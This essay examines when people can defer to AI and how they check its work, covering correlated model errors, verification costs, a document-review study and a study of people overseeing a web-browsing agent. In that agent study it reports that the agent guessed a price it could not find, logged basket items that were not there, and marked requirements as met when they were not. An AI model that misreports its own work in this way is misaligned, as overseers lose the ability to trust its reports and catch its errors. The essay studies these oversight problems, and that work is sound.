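A track record can justify deferring completely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument, which philosophers first developed for human authorities. If a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will make the fewest mistakes by adopting its answer. Giving your own view some weight only brings back some of your errors. The tax adviser who gets 75 questions right and works with an AI that gets 85 right would do better to copy the AI's answers, unless she can settle most of their disagreements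 correctly.

In one respect, AI should do well on this test, because anyone can give a model a thousand cases with known answers, which nobody could do with every doctor. But the record has to cover the kind of work the model will be used for. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial firms. One model was 92.7% accurate overall but only 31.9% accurate at checking whether an account's closing balance matched its transactions. Someone who knew only the overall figure could have trusted it with a check it usually got wrong.

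The track record also has to come from the system in use. A surgeon's record still applies to her the next year, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the new version may fail at different things.

Lange thinks few current systems have earned this kind of deference. To earn it, a system would need sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when it is going wrong. He thinks medical imaging software comes closest when it has been clinically tested and does one narrow job. The eye-screening program IDx-DR fits that description well. A general chatbot used for tax, contracts and medical advice does not, because nobody has defined the field in which it is supposed to be reliable.

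### Asking another model

A patient who doubts a diagnosis can see another doctor, and Hardwig points out that laypeople often assess experts by asking other experts. A user of AI can put the same question to another model in seconds, but models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

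Someone who hasn't marked the answers can't tell which model is best, and might still do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. But models' mistakes may overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models, and models from the same developer, make more similar mistakes than others do.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

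shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each accepts 10% of false claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept it 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time. The second opinion is still useful, since one model alone would accept 10%, but it removes fewer errors than a user would expect if she assumed the models were independent.

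Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Office workers should expect a much lower rate, because the tests paired false claims with their true opposites, which made false claims unusually common.

Using models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, using a different model family lowered the correlation between mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Shared errors rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the overlap in mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two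 votes' worth of independent information.

A user with no expertise can partly check a model's judgement by asking whether a claim is true and, in a separate conversation, whether its opposite is true. If the model accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 cases out of 100, and in 6 of those they also accept the true opposite. The user can detect an error in those 6. In the other 4, both models consistently hold the wrong view, and the user cannot use this check to tell that they are wrong.

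Human second opinions are not independent either, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and colleagues. None of these studies measured how much doctors' mistakes overlap, so they don't show that asking a second model is worse than asking a second doctor.

### When is a check worth its cost?

People can sometimes check AI's work but have good reason not to bother. A check pays when

chance of an error × loss from the error × chance of catching it > cost of the check

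Suppose an error in a report costs a firm $10,000, and a reviewer costs $160 per report. The last two columns of the table give the average cost per report in three cases.

| Errors | Reviewer catches | Value of the check | Average cost if nobody checks | Average cost with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $400 | $500 | $260 |
| 1% | 80% | $80 | $100 | $180 |
| 5% | 20% | $100 | $500 | $560 |

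With a skilled reviewer, checking is worthwhile only if the AI makes errors in more than 2% of reports. The firm should therefore check every report if the error rate is 5%, but approve them all unread if it is 1%. Approving without judging can thus be reasonable when errors are rare enough.

An unskilled reviewer's check isn't worth the $160 it costs, but without it the firm loses an average of $500 a report to errors, so the AI may not be worth using. Suppose the AI saves $300 a report compared with a specialist who makes no such errors. A firm with a skilled reviewer gains $40 a report, because errors and checking cost it $260, while a firm without one loses $200. The strongest form of the worry about people who can't check is that they may be wrong to have delegated the work, even though it is sensible to skip a check that would achieve little.

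The rule requires an error rate, and a firm can learn that rate only if someone who can recognise errors looks for them. Suppose 5% of reports contain an error and an unskilled reviewer catches 20% of those errors. She will find about one bad report in every 100. If her manager assumes that she catches everything, he will conclude that the AI is 99% accurate and that no reviewer is worth $160 a report. In fact, a skilled reviewer would save the firm $240 a report after her fee. To estimate the error rate, the firm could pay a specialist $32,000 to check 200 reports chosen at random. She would find about eight faulty ones if the rate were 5% and one or two if it were 1%.

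The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never rejects sound work. If she sent back 10% of the sound reports and each cost $500 to redo, each check would cost nearly $50 more on average. And the calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a one-in-10,000 chance of losing a million, although the larger loss might bankrupt a small firm.

### Work that gets cheaper faster than checking

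Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of checking to become the main limit on what firms gain from AI. In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A programmer learns within milliseconds that her code won't compile, while an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether she was right. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay in the cost of checking, not just the hours spent on it, because the expert remains answerable for undiscovered mistakes. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more. If a partner checks twice as fast as an associate and earns three times as much, her check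 costs 50% more than the associate's.

In their account, a task is safe to automate when the machine is cheaper than a person and a person can also afford to check the result. They worry about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". They think the cost of checking explains why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They expect the zone to grow as agents take on longer work and as firms train fewer of the juniors who would later become expert checkers.

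Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and don't measure the cost of producing work or the cost of checking it. Producing work has clearly become much cheaper. Their claim that checking will stay expensive is less certain because, as they acknowledge, better tools can make it cheaper.

Mathematics provides an extreme example of work that is easy to check. A mathematician, or an AI, can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. Readers don't need to trust whoever wrote it, because a proof with a wrong step fails the check. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what people think it means, but that may take only one page of reading, even when the proof runs to thousands of lines.

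A strategy memo is near the opposite extreme. Suppose an AI system advises a furniture company to open shops in Brazil. A reviewer can trace the figures to their sources and redo the arithmetic, but whether the advice is good depends on the next five years. Even then, nobody will see what would have happened if the company had not expanded, and competent strategists may disagree now about the advice. A review therefore catches factual errors much more reliably than a bad recommendation, though the bad recommendation probably costs the company more.

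Much office work can be checked only in part. Someone can compare a spreadsheet of payments with the bank statement or run a program against tests, but neither check covers everything that could be wrong. People can also make work easier to check, for example by asking the AI to list the assumptions its recommendation depends on.

### How much would a regulated firm have to review?

Ahuja's study of document work measures the burden of checking. It covers tasks such as extracting the terms of an investment fund, screening names against a reference list and summarising long filings. Ahuja tested four models in three set-ups. In the first, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source and state its confidence for each item. In the third, it then reread and corrected its own work. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up three times.

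Of the 72 combinations, 57 got everything right in a single run on one document, which is roughly what managers see in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard for everyday use, which required 99% accuracy, the same answer each time, citations that appeared in the source, and a stated confidence that helped separate right answers from wrong.

Ahuja then worked out how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. The reviewer starts with the items the tool is least confident about and stops at a threshold set on earlier cases.

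| Set-up | Share a person must review | Error limit held | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% follows from the method, since a reviewer has no reason to skip one item instead of another when the tool states no confidence. The 49% is more informative. Asking for citations and confidence did not make the models more accurate, but it let a reviewer skip half the output with only a moderate risk of missing too much. Self-checking more than doubled the time and produced no measurable gain in accuracy, which fits the evidence that a model has the same blind spots when it checks its own work.

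Stated confidence is not always a useful guide to what needs checking. For summaries of real fund documents, the chance that a correct statement carried higher confidence than an incorrect one was about 52%, barely better than chance. A reviewer who skipped the confident statements would have skipped statements almost at random.

Ahuja worked alone, chose the standards himself and used mostly artificial documents, which are tidier than real ones, so a real firm might have to review more. One of his mistakes shows how hard checking is. The answer key for a question about classifying a client was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third gained marks for giving the same wrong answer as the key. All his automatic checks passed, and he found the mistake only because a result looked implausible.

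Ahuja concludes that a tool can pay for itself even if people review all its output, provided that checking is much quicker than doing the work, as with extracting terms from a contract. The tool does not pay for itself when checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as with most questions of judgement.

### Watching an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to review than a document, because the mistake may be in a step the agent took before reaching its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser on the user's behalf and shows each step with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

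In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Another participant ordered a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

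The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

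In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the agent's log and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. New participants judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary interface | Interface with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

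Participants found errors sooner, but their accuracy barely changed, and they became more confident when they were wrong. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met. The study had only 12 participants, so the true differences could easily be larger or smaller. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability".

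Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the browser, so many did the task themselves. Doing this at work would cancel most of the time the agent saved. Some participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday use, and even Anthropic's staff would struggle to read everything their agents write.

### Delegating judgement and keeping it

One argument for delegating judgement is that many people who ask a chatbot about a lease or a tax form would otherwise have guessed rather than consulted a lawyer or an accountant. Hardwig argues that a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake still does better than she would alone. If AI is more accurate than she is, the same reasoning applies, and her inability to check the answer is a reason to use it.

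Lange accepts much of this but rejects complete deference, because even a superior source may not have considered everything the user knows. He proposes that people defer by default to a system with a proven record, and withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- The question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
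- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

Suppose a bakery owner asks an AI system whether she can deduct the cost of her van from her taxes. She doesn't mention that her son uses the van at weekends, and she would need some knowledge of tax to realise that this matters. The British experiment with medical problems suggests that people often leave out such details, so a system that asks the right questions would help her more than advice to stay alert.

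Lange also expects his approach to preserve people's skills, because they have to stay engaged enough to notice when one of these situations arises. He offers no evidence for this. Someone who defers unless something looks wrong may practise as little as someone who always defers.

A better argument for keeping some judgement is that many decisions at work depend on what someone wants as well as on evidence. Hardwig limits his case to claims for which there is evidence, such as whether smoking causes cancer. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the participants who noticed wanted to use different ones, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. In another task, a participant who received five of six matching recipes decided that five was enough. No track record could have shown that the agent was right about these choices, because the participants were deciding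 what would count as right. The furniture company faces the same kind of choice about Brazil when it decides how much risk to accept.

Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A manager may rely on an analyst who relies on a survey, as long as somebody conducted the survey. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, apply his idea of dependence to AI agents that increasingly rely on one another for information. They argue that trustworthy agents must be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong and honest in their handling of evidence, and recommend technical records of where information came from. If an agent writes a market summary from other AI summaries, several sources may agree even though nobody collected any market data. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants worried about this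 when the agent took its answers from AI-generated summaries in search results.

Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight weakens the abilities it requires, since people who mostly approve an agent's actions lose practice and stop paying attention. The evidence that AI weakens skills is mixed, but their point about attention is well supported by decades of research on automation. This is a reason to keep doing some work by hand, at least for people who have to catch the mistakes.

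### Who answers for the errors?

One reason to trust a doctor is that she can lose her licence if she is careless. By contrast, AI providers often pass responsibility for mistakes to the user. Mitchell and colleagues point out that chatbots tell people to check important information and agents ask for approval as they work, but that neither usually gives users the means to judge what they are checking or approving. People who get many approval requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. Under the European Union's AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems, including by staying alert to automation bias and overriding the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules hardly consider whether a person could realistically do this at every decision.

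A signature from someone who cannot check the work gives the client a person to blame, but does little to make the work correct. To reduce errors, responsibility has to fall on someone who can prevent or fix them. Suppose the firm with the $10,000 loss could pass $8,000 of it on to its client. At a 5% error rate, a skilled check would save the firm only $80, so it would not pay $160 for one, even though the check would save the firm and its client $400 in total. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen throughout the economy, with firms keeping the gains from unchecked AI while other people bear much of the harm.

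Catalini and colleagues recommend that the law make firms bear the losses their AI systems cause, and they expect companies to compete by guaranteeing results instead of just selling software. A company that promises to pay for its system's mistakes has to estimate how often it makes them, so customers can infer something about its reliability from the price, even if they can't check a single answer. Under certain conditions, the maker of IDx-DR already accepts responsibility for its program's diagnoses. To make such guarantees common, Catalini and colleagues would have companies report incidents in a standard form and keep records of what their agents did, so that insurers could price the risk.

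Guarantees of this kind depend on being able to show that the system made a mistake. A clinic can find out that a program missed an eye disease by having a specialist examine the patient. If the furniture company's Brazilian shops fail, the seller of the AI system can blame the exchange rate, the shop managers or bad luck, and nobody can prove otherwise, so an insurer would find it hard to cover the advice. The company's directors would still have to explain the decision to their shareholders, which they could hardly do if they had never weighed the reasons themselves.
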